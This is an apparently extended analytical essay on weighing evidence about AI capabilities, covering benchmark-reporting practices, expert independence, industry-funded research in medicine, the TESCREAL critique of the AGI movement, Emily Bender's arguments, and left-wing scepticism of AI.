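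A developer can report a flattering score without meaning to deceive anyone. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. Their scores depend on the wording of the instructions, or prompt, they receive. For most models, the reported score was above the median of the scores the same model achieved with a range of plausible prompts. Developers may simply have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

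Readers cannot correct for undisclosed choices of method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, warns that scores in different companies' announcements are comparable only with large margins of error. When the Olmo 3 project repeated tests of its finished open model under the same set-up, most had a standard deviation of between 0.25 and 1.5 points, and changing the prompts could move scores further. *The novelty exposed* (2026) looked at 40 technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download. Only eight were based on rerunning all the compared models under one set-up, while 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. A difference between two scores may therefore come from the test procedures rather than the models.

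Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a system that they cannot identify or obtain. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of commercial systems that read images of the eye, but only 27 percent reported which version of the software they tested. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* notes that by the time a study appears, a newer version has often replaced the one it evaluated.

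Companies are not always less open than universities. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) compared how fully papers at five AI conferences documented seven things that others would need to reproduce the work. Academic papers did better at first, but papers with industry authors began to overtake them in 2018. Industry's share of the papers fell over roughly the same period, so companies may have become more selective about what they publish. Readers can check whether a particular paper gives its methods, which is more useful than knowing whether companies or universities usually give theirs.

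### How many voices?

People often support a claim about AI by counting the experts who believe it. Goldman shows when the count matters. If X and Y both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio for their joint belief is:

[P(X believes it if true) / P(X believes it if false)] × [P(Y believes it if X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it if X does and it is false)]

The first fraction is the value of X's opinion alone, and the second is what Y's opinion adds. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If X is the guru and Y is a follower, Y will agree with X whether the claim is true or false, so the second fraction is 1/1 and Y adds nothing. More followers add nothing either, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru.

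This can happen even if Y is not a blind follower. If Y agrees with 80 percent of X's true beliefs and 80 percent of X's false ones, the fraction is 0.80/0.80, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. That can happen if Y has separate evidence, as a second eyewitness does, or if Y considers X's reasons, looks for objections that X missed, and finds none that undermine them.

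In the invented example, ten eager promoters who reached their views independently would raise the estimate from 0.30 to about 0.70, even though each is a weak source. If nine of them repeat the first, it rises only to 0.34. Most real groups fall between these extremes. Members of a movement read the same essays and learn from the same teachers, so the 30,000 signatures on the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training are much weaker evidence than 30,000 separate investigations. Likewise, a hundred critics who all cite the same article about AI's failures provide much less evidence than a hundred who investigated separately.

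A smaller group can therefore outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. For example, Goldman argues that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, their numbers would be no reason to believe them. He thinks scientists in general do more than echo one another. Where they criticise each other's work, he says, outsiders may presume they are partly independent.

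*When experts disagree* (2006) objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that his formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's algebra is correct for anyone who is equally likely to agree with X's true and false beliefs, but fewer people may fit that description than his examples suggest. Followers often choose their leaders, and if they tend to pick leaders who have been right before, a leader's following is some evidence of reliability and the second fraction is above 1. A movement's following is therefore stronger evidence if it recruits people through its record of successful predictions than if it recruits them through friendship or salary.

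Selection effects can make even independent, honest researchers' reports misleading. If five honest researchers each run the independent test once and a company publicises only one who reports a pass, that report raises the estimate to 0.51, by the same arithmetic as for the five tests. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes one version of this, "industrial selection", in which companies fund scientists whose views and methods already suit them, then leave them to work freely. Because the company changes nobody's mind, a critic who looks for corrupt researchers may find none.

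Selection can also affect which questions get studied. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals and found that 49 percent had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Articles with such ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and scarce in research on platform dynamics. The study cannot show that funding caused this pattern, and it did not test whether the articles' findings favoured the companies. But if funding does favour questions about users, a reader could know too little about the platforms even after checking every published paper and finding no errors.

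### Statements against interest

The eager promoter's silence changed the estimate much more than the announcement did. You would have expected the announcement with probability 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80, or about 0.85, so hearing it could change your estimate only a little. Silence was unlikely, and it was four times as likely if the system lacked the ability as if it had it.

An open admission can count for even more. Suppose the probability that the promoter would say the system lacks the ability is 0.01 if the system has it and 0.10 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, and the admission lowers the estimate from 0.30 to 0.04. Similarly, the US Federal Rules of Evidence let a court hear certain out-of-court statements by someone who cannot testify, if the statements were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them.

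The principle applies equally to critics. If a committed sceptic had a 0.20 probability of conceding that the system has the ability when it does, and a 0.02 probability when it does not, a concession would raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.81. The sceptic's usual denial would lower it only to 0.26. Partisan sources on either side are therefore most informative where they agree with their opponents.

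It can be hard to tell what a speaker's interest is. Bristow and colleagues point out that a company's warnings about the dangers of its own model, which seem to go against its interest, also advertise the model's power. An admission of an embarrassing failure is easier to interpret because it is less useful as advertising.

Compulsory admissions are also weaker evidence than voluntary ones. EMNLP and ACL, two leading conferences on language AI, made a section on limitations mandatory in 2022 and 2023. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, found that only 95 of the 15,944 papers that the two conferences accepted under the rule lacked a separate section. Including one is therefore almost no evidence of candour, and authors can choose which weaknesses to mention. To classify what these sections contained, Thaeprasit and colleagues needed categories for material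 that was not a limitation, including the strengths of the method. An admission is still useful evidence when it names a specific weakness that damages the paper's main claim.

### The effect of funding in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how study results differ with the funder's interests. The largest body of evidence is in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The review combined 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

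The review reports risk ratios, which divide how often something happened in industry-sponsored studies by how often it happened in the others.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
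| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | No grade in the summary |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies did. The interval for harms is too wide to show whether sponsored and independent studies differ. The last row suggests that readers should look at a sponsored study's results before its conclusions, because the two agree less often than in other studies.

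Standard quality checks did not explain the difference. Industry-sponsored studies were no worse at randomly assigning patients to treatments or following them up, and they were better at blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who found none of the usual faults would still have had reason to ask who paid, because companies can affect a result in ways these checks miss, such as comparing their drug with a weak alternative.

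The review's search for papers ended in 2015. Nineteen papers measured how large the drugs' effects appeared to be, but their findings varied, and they reported their data too differently for Cochrane to combine them. Nobody assigned sponsors to products at random, so companies may have sponsored better products. This kind of comparison therefore can't prove Cochrane's conclusion that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results.

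A risk ratio also can't be used as a likelihood ratio, because it compares results by sponsor rather than by whether the claim is true. Suppose that 30 percent of products work, and that the test from the invented example passes 90 percent of those that work and 10 percent of those that don't, so 34 percent pass overall. A risk ratio of 1.27 would raise that to 43 percent for sponsored tests. On a harsh interpretation, all the extra passes go to products that don't work, which then pass 23 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 3.9, and a pass raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.63 instead of 0.79. On a generous interpretation, companies test honestly but choose better products. If 41 percent of theirs work, the same 43 percent will pass, and the likelihood ratio stays at 9. Even on the harsh interpretation, a sponsored pass is some evidence that a product works, so the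 example doesn't support ignoring sponsored results altogether.

The size of the effect varies between fields. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by companies. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. That comparison includes no trials without industry money. A review of 67 infant-formula trials, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, found no significant link between funding and conclusions. But only 11 of its trials clearly had non-industry funding, so it could easily have missed a difference of the size Cochrane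 found. Seven of those 11 were positive, compared with 32 of the 40 that industry funded.

### Is there a comparable study of AI?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared AI companies' reported capability results with those of independent researchers across many systems, as Cochrane did for medicine. The comparison would be harder for AI. *Epistemic Corruption* explains that most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, and that trials in one area are often similar enough to combine. AI developers use different tests and set-ups. In *The novelty exposed*, only eight of the 40 reports included any third-party evaluation, so there would often be no independent results to compare.

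In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found that 27.65 percent of 58,687 papers on language AI had at least one author from industry, and that the share exceeded a third in 2024. They did not test whether those papers reported better results. They note that the ACL, the association behind the field's main conferences, did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. Voluntary disclosure may not fill the gap. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' study of social media research, 42 percent of the articles that declared no competing interests had ties that the journals' rules covered.

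Other work addresses only related questions. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) measures the influence of company-funded papers, mainly through citations, but does not test whether their results are inflated. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, notes that GitHub funded trials of its own assistant, Copilot. The review relies on independent studies where it can, but does not calculate how far their results differ from those of the GitHub-funded trials.

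Medical AI provides a few direct comparisons between industry and independent findings. In the review of stroke software, the most favourable claims about one new use, detecting blockages in medium-sized arteries, often came from manufacturers, while independent comparisons of rival products found broadly similar performance. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, a review of software that detects broken bones in medical images, compared four industry-funded studies with 11 others. The software caught 94 percent of fractures in the industry-funded studies and 89 percent in the rest, but it correctly cleared 86 percent of patients without fractures in the industry-funded studies and 90 percent in the rest. Dividing the rate of correct alarms by the rate of false ones gives a likelihood ratio of about 6.7 for the industry-funded studies and 8.9 for the others,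 so the industry-funded results were slightly worse by that measure. The confidence intervals overlap, and four studies are too few to show whether funding had any effect.

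## Do the roots of the AGI movement cast doubt on its claims about AI?

The best-known argument about the roots of the AGI movement is in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which the computer scientist Gebru and the philosopher Torres published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They argue that so many organisations treat AGI as the obvious goal of AI research because of seven ideologies with roots in eugenics. In an earlier Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres called these ideologies "a central reason" why companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind pursue AGI. This is a claim about why people build AI systems, and it doesn't address what the systems can do.

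### The seven ideologies

| Ideology | Central idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become "posthuman", with longer lives and greater mental powers | The word dates from 1957, the movement from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, through technology and free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will cause a sudden break in human history | An Extropian coined the word in 1991 |
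| Cosmism (modern) | Posthumans and sentient machines should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and powerful AI is among the most important things to reason about | LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
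| Longtermism | The far future could contain so many people that shaping it matters more than almost anything happening now | Oxford, late 2010s |

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows the paper section by section, traces the origins of these ideologies. The biologist Julian Huxley gave transhumanism its name in 1957, when he wrote that the human species could "transcend itself". Two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. The organised transhumanist movement began only in 1988, with the Extropy Institute.

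From then on the links are close. Globaia counts the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the Extropians. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. Longtermists use that figure to argue that the future is overwhelmingly important. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and the investor Peter Thiel gave it more than $1.6 million. Thiel also invested in DeepMind, after one of its founders approached him in the wake of the 2010 Singularity Summit. Another DeepMind founder, Shane Legg, had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a book published in 2007.

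The same circle helped fund the companies that followed. Thiel, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, a funder aligned with effective altruism, added $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

This evidence shows that people who had hoped for or feared superhuman AI since the 1990s helped found and fund the companies now trying to build it. The link from those people back to eugenics is looser, because it depends on Huxley and on attitudes that Gebru and Torres find in both movements. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) mentions a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and intelligence. Globaia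 adds messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. Those messages are better evidence than Huxley's presidency because they record what people in the modern movement thought.

Some ideologies fit the tree less well than others. Effective altruism, for example, first focused on global poverty. *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia article by Torres, gives the AGI movement a second root in nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. Funding links also need careful checking. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

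### What do Gebru and Torres conclude?

Their main thesis is moral. They argue that the "normative framework" behind much of the pursuit of AGI, meaning its ideas about what is worth pursuing, comes from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They say that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread in the AGI movement, and that its systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. Some of the harms they describe would be grounds for serious complaint against any company, whatever its origins. For example, *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters.

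Their second thesis, stated in the abstract, is that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but cannot appropriately test an undefined system like AGI for safety. AGI's promoters define it in very different ways. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while an early definition by Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel requires a program with its own "worries" and "feelings". A tester who doesn't know what a system is for cannot list the conditions under which it has to be safe. One of the paper's examples is Galactica, a model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems, among other things. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

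Other people have reached similar conclusions without mentioning eugenics. The security firm Trail of Bits, in its *ToB NTIA Comments* to a US government agency, wrote that generative models have so many possible applications that their risks are intractable to evaluate. It proposed that developers specify the conditions in which a model is meant to operate, as they do for automated vehicles. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues warned in *Science* that some future AI systems may be impossible to test safely. Bengio is a leading voice on the danger of losing control of AI, so both the movement and its critics include people who see testing as a problem.

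Even if the engineering thesis is right that nobody can test a model for every use, people can still test whether it translates Amharic or finds errors in tax returns. The thesis also doesn't imply that the model can do little, since the difficulty is greatest for systems with a great many uses.

Gebru and Torres's stated conclusions include no claim about what AI can do. They do not infer from the movement's eugenic roots that existing models lack the abilities their makers report, or that AGI is impossible. They complain that researchers don't seriously question whether AGI can be built, and according to Jaiswal they point out that earlier attempts largely failed, but those doubts rest on the record of AI research. When they discuss a particular ability, they cite how well models perform. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said that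 investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although studies showed that the big models did poorly in those languages. That evidence bore directly on a capability claim in 2023, but newer models would have to be tested separately.

Bristow and colleagues report that some researchers in AI ethics go further and think the influence of these ideologies undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The moral criticism follows if Gebru and Torres are right about the values, but the intellectual criticism requires an argument that bad values have led people to wrong beliefs about machines.

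### Replies to Gebru and Torres

Ozy Brennan (2024), in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, objects that the label lumps together people who disagree with one another, and says that the real disagreement is factual. Suppose two people care equally about the Kenyan workers and about their own grandchildren, but only one of them thinks that AI could kill everyone within twenty years. They will have very different priorities even if their values are the same. The danger is a reason to act if it is real, and the priorities of the people who worry about it are mistaken if it isn't, whatever their history or their interest in IQ.

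The critics can answer that facts do not explain everything, since someone may accept that AI could cause human extinction and still reject a calculation in which 10⁵⁸ possible people outweigh those now alive. As for the charge that the critics lump people together, Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works on AGI subscribes to the ideologies. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page also quotes Torres's view that the effective altruists, who often fear AGI, and the effective accelerationists, who want it as soon as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

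That may be true of their hopes, but it makes it hard to argue from their shared origins that their factual claims are false. Yudkowsky thinks that AGI built in the near future would almost certainly kill everyone, and accelerationists deny this. If coming from the TESCREAL tradition showed that a claim was false, both Yudkowsky's claim and its denial would be false, which is impossible. At most, the shared origins are a reason to give little weight to either group's confidence.

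In a different reply, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), James Hughes, a sociologist and prominent transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh accuse the critics of left-wing conspiracy reasoning that groups together philosophies with incompatible principles. The accusation is unfair to the evidence about people and money, because the founders published their manifestos and journalists reported the investments. It is stronger against the idea that the ideologies drive people who have never heard of them. Jaiswal says that Gebru and Torres think some people working on AGI may not see how close they are to TESCREAL views. This could be true, since engineers often work towards goals that someone else chose. But if a critic treats both agreement and ignorance as signs of the ideology's influence, there is no way to find out whether the influence exists. A better approach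 would be to show who chose the goal and what the engineers would have worked on otherwise.

The blogger Matthew Adelstein objects to judging ideas about AI by their ancestry. These ideas have more than one origin, so it is easy to pick a discreditable one. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. *The Singularity Prophets* (Current Affairs, 2020) recounts that the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in every such activity could design still better machines, which could do the same in turn. But each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Neither Good's politics nor the fact that he and Turing helped break Nazi codes affects whether that objection is right.

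### "Artificial intelligence" as a marketing term

The linguist Emily Bender traces a different set of roots. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for an Oxford encyclopedia, Bender (2026) says the term "artificial intelligence" was marketing from the start. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in a 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College, where they wanted to study a mixture of problems, including programming languages, neural networks and machines that improve themselves. Bender says they needed a name that would cover the whole mixture, appeal to funders, and distinguish their work from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field of cybernetics. She thinks sellers still use the term this way, applying it to protein-folding software, translation, recommendation systems and chatbots so that each product gains credibility from the others.

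This history supports a warning against judging one "AI" product by what another has done. A hospital that hears that "AI" has predicted the shapes of proteins has learned nothing about whether an "AI" product can schedule its nurses. Inferring one from the other relies on their shared name, which Bender's account explains. But McCarthy's fundraising is not evidence about either product, and the hospital can assess each one separately.

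Bender also makes the factual claim that the technologies called AI are "all separate systems", and that even those with similar components are "all purpose-built". She supports this by listing systems, from chess programs to face recognition, rather than inferring it from the events of 1955. She argues that calling these systems one thing creates the illusion of a machine that learns flexibly.

The claim is correct about many items on Bender's list. A program that predicts protein structures, for example, cannot recommend a film. But the claim is wrong about large language models if "purpose-built" means that each task needs its own system. Bender lists translation software and language models separately, citing a 1993 paper for the first and a 2020 paper on OpenAI's GPT-3 for the second. In the 2020 paper, however, researchers tested a single model on translation, arithmetic and question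 answering, giving it instructions and examples instead of retraining it for each task. People now use the same general-purpose model to translate a letter, find a fault in a program and describe a photograph.

Bender could reply that such a model still has one purpose, because she describes it as modelling which word forms tend to occur together and repeatedly producing likely next words. But then "purpose-built" describes how developers trained the system, not how many tasks it can do. Her description also omits later training, in which developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers and, for problems with checkable solutions, rewards for correct answers. This doesn't settle whether the result deserves the name "intelligence". Drawing on *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul, Hancox-Li and colleagues, 2025), Bender distinguishes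 three senses in which researchers call a system general. A system may work on data its developers did not use, an algorithm may suit many tasks if developers train it separately for each, or a system may learn as flexibly as people do. A model that handles many tasks without retraining goes beyond the second sense, but that doesn't prove it meets the third.

### The chatbot illusion

Bender has a better argument from origins, about why users believe what they do. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple rules. If someone typed "You hate me", it could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and psychologists discussed using it to widen access to therapy.

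Bender explains this with research on how people interpret language. Readers go beyond the words to work out what the writer must have been trying to convey, which requires them to imagine a mind behind the text. They do this automatically, even when a machine produced the text.

This is a strong debunking argument. ELIZA is independent evidence that the process misleads people, since it seemed to understand them when it did not. Anyone who says "I have talked to it, and it clearly understands me" therefore has a poor reason for the belief, as does an investor who was won over by a conversation. Bender thinks the illusion has helped attract venture capital, and she cites an estimate that global investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024. To the extent that she is right, the size of the investment is not separate evidence that the systems work.

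The illusion does not affect every kind of evidence. If a model writes a program to sort a company's invoices, people can check whether the order is right without imagining that the model has a mind. The argument also does not show that current models are no more capable than ELIZA. Bender acknowledges that the newer systems are more complex, but argues that they too only manipulate linguistic form. This claim is about how the models work, so it needs evidence from the models.

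*The AI Con*, which Bender wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna in 2025, adds the charge that companies hide human labour, under the slogan "AI is always people". The slogan covers two very different situations. In the first, people write the texts that developers train a model on, and workers label data and rate answers. This may be exploitation, but if the finished model works, it works regardless of who labelled its data. In the second, people secretly do the work while customers think a machine is doing it. Bender's examples include workers in India who handled purchases in Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, and a supposed AI programming service whose programmers were human. The claims about the machine were false to the extent that people were doing the work. Sellers have an incentive to hide these workers, which is a good reason to ask whether people were secretly doing the work in a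 demonstration.

### AI as ideology

Bender also calls AI an ideology, meaning a way of organising people and the world. She quotes the researcher Ali Alkhatib, who describes it as a project "to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals" towards central powers. In September 2025, for example, Albania's prime minister gave a chatbot named Diella the status of a cabinet minister and said it would decide public contracts to prevent corruption. Bender objects that such decisions almost certainly require judgement, and that elected politicians are shirking their duty to exercise it. Citizens could also object that nobody elected Diella, even if it always chose the best bidder.

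In 2026 the political charge sharpened into a dispute over whether AI is a "fascist artifact". Bender cites an earlier version of the charge by Dan McQuillan, who wrote in 2022 of "resonances" between AI and fascistic solutions to social problems, and pointed to AI's dependence on surveillance and centralised control. The idea that an artifact can have politics is older. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that some technologies require particular forms of power. His example was the atom bomb, which needs a strict chain of command, though the bomb's politics don't affect whether it would explode.

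The same is true of AI. If police use face recognition to track protesters, a system that identifies them correctly may be more dangerous than one that doesn't. Bender herself says the stakes of face recognition are high both when it is accurate and when it fails. Someone who considers AI a fascist artifact can therefore hold any opinion about how well it works, and showing that it works would not answer the political charge.

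Bender's history of the computer as a metaphor for the brain comes closer to addressing what AI can do. Descartes compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery, nineteenth-century writers compared it to a piano, and twentieth-century writers compared it to a telephone network. Each generation seems to have borrowed its latest technology, so the fact that "the brain is a computer" feels obvious today is weak evidence that it is true. This undercuts one argument for AGI, that brains are computers and so computers must be able to do whatever brains do. It does not help assess a claim about a particular machine, which may do a task by a method that no brain uses, just as chess computers beat people without playing as people do.

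### AGI as myth and religion

*The AGI Mythology* (2025), a chapter by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, treats AGI as a commercial story. It describes ChatGPT and similar products as brilliant marketing, which the companies use as proof that more great advances are "just around the corner". It also reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. A model could meet that definition while failing at most intellectual tasks, and a much better model could fall short because its owner gave it away. The meaning of an announcement that a company has achieved AGI therefore depends on which definition it used, and this would be true even if the company had no interest in profit.

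Some promoters of AGI have argued that history was already heading towards it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses two essays that make this argument. One divides human history into a series of named Ages, with AGI as the next. In the other, AGI speeds humanity towards a moral destination it was already approaching. According to the paper, these narratives make the decisions of particular firms and investors look like a law of history that nobody chose. This is a sound objection to using destiny as evidence, because a list of past ages provides no information about when, or whether, the next one will arrive. The objection does not apply to forecasts based on measured progress, which do not need such a list.

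Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* relays an essay in which James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, judges predictions of superintelligence by their origins. He says they have little to do with scientific consensus and emerge "from particular corridors of power", and he finds it suspicious that those who warn most loudly about superintelligence are building it. That is a fair reason not to accept the forecast on their authority. But builders would also be the first to see a real danger, so we cannot tell from their position alone whether the warning is propaganda or early knowledge.

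The comparison with religion is the broadest of these arguments. Gebru and Torres say that the TESCREAL ideologies share an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world, in which AGI either abolishes suffering and death or destroys humanity. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* compares such expectations with much older ones, including first-century hopes about Simon bar Giora, a Jewish rebel leader whom some saw as a possible messiah. DAIR's reading list includes an article in which Torres calls longtermism a secular religion.

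Claims about AGI do resemble prophecy, but they can still rest on evidence. Nuclear war would also resemble a biblical apocalypse, with fire, mass death and judgement on human folly, but physicists did not base their estimates of it on scripture. Even Ray Kurzweil, who promises that people will transcend their "frail bodies", bases his predicted dates on the growth of computing power. One can examine that growth and ask whether faster computers are enough to bring about what he predicts.

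The psychological explanation is also incomplete, because a longing for immortality could explain why optimists believe in AGI but not why people who expect it to kill them do. A critic can say that fear produces belief as well as hope does, but then almost any opinion about AI would count as religious. The comparison with religion becomes useful when it points to behaviour that can be checked. If a group kept moving the date of AGI after each failure without changing its reasoning, or could name no result that would alter its view, outsiders would have good reason to distrust its forecasts, whether or not its members hoped for paradise.

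### How critics use the argument now

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) use the TESCREAL thesis to argue that AI safety research's neglect of anti-Black racism "is not an accident" but a result of the field's intellectual roots. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on AI and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of the total to 6.4 percent. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

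Silva and Oduro stated in advance what results would count against them, which makes this a better test than a collection of quotations. But part of the gap follows from their definitions. They assigned each paper to only one field. They defined ethics to include research on discrimination, and defined safety as research on problems such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would usually count as ethics. Their finding about conferences is less affected by this problem. Three ethics conferences published only 2.5 percent of all the papers, but 55 percent of the 254 that focused on race.

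Even a large gap would not show that eugenics caused it. Researchers may have divided the work between two fields, or learned different methods. Silva and Oduro found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, which suit harms that researchers can measure by running a model. Supporting the historical explanation would require comparing safety researchers with ties to the TESCREAL movement to those without.

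The gap can still matter for claims about what AI can do, because a system may fail on groups it wasn't tested on. Silva and Oduro cite research by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, who in 2018 examined commercial programs that classified faces by gender. The programs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, which a good average score had concealed. So when a developer says that a system recognises faces or understands speech, the testers' backgrounds are a reason to ask whose faces or speech they used.

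### The weakest argument and the strongest

The weakest argument from these roots to doubt about AI's abilities goes as follows:

1. The goal of AGI came from transhumanism, and a leading eugenicist gave transhumanism its name.
2. Eugenics was bad science and did terrible harm.
3. Therefore the claims that the AGI movement makes about AI are false.

Even if both premises are true, the argument meets almost none of the conditions for a sound argument from origins. It doesn't show that Huxley's ideas explain why an engineer today believes that a model can write software. It gives no reason to think that eugenic ancestry makes people wrong about software, and it uses no evidence from the software itself. The conclusion also goes far beyond the premises. The critics could not accept the same test if it were applied to them, since researchers who measure bias in AI systems often use Galton and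 Pearson's correlation coefficient.

A much better argument leaves eugenics out:

1. Many of the people who founded and funded the leading AGI organisations expected superhuman AI, and thought it enormously important, before any system gave strong evidence that it was near.
2. They supported people and projects that shared this expectation.
3. People who expect a result, or profit from it, tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour.
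4. The evidence about general intelligence and about future systems is ambiguous, and much of it comes from these organisations.
5. Therefore the agreement among them that AGI is near is weaker evidence than their numbers and expertise suggest.

Gebru and Torres's history of people and money is good evidence for the first premise and part of the second. It shows where grants and investments went, but not how companies choose their staff. The history of the field supports the third premise. Bender notes that early AI researchers promised more than they could deliver, and that critical official reports in 1966 and 1973 led the US and British governments to cut their funding. The fourth premise limits the argument to forecasts and to broad judgements such as "this model is generally intelligent".

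It is reasonable to discount the consensus somewhat, but how far depends on how many people formed the belief independently of the movement. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, seems to be one of them. In 2023 he said that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had changed his mind after seeing what recent language models could do, which recruitment by transhumanists does not explain. He may have misjudged the models, but showing that would require evidence about what they can do.

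## Do the politics of AI's critics cast doubt on their scepticism?

People who believe in AI's abilities also argue from origins. In early 2026 the writer Dan Kagan-Kans argued in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, that left-wing intellectuals had convinced themselves that AI was something to hate, mock and ignore. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, by a contributor to that socialist magazine, makes the same complaint from within the left. Kagan-Kans also explained why the critics think as they do, and readers can easily mistake that explanation for evidence that the critics are wrong.

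### The "autocomplete" view

Kagan-Kans quotes four left-leaning publications. The Nation compared what AI "knows" to what a calculator knows about 2 plus 3. The New Republic wrote that chatbots predict the next word and cannot think, and the New York Review of Books called them plagiarists. The magazine n+1 said they process patterns but are not intelligent, and forecast that AI's progress would stall. The technology writer Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Against the Current (2026), a socialist magazine that Kagan-Kans does not quote, similarly dismisses "artificial intelligence" as a meaningless marketing term.

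A critic's chosen quotations can show that a view exists on the left, but not how common it is. A writer in the London Review of Books says of AI in programming that "the technology works, and the jobs are disappearing". Kagan-Kans himself names exceptions, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who has warned about AI's dangers.

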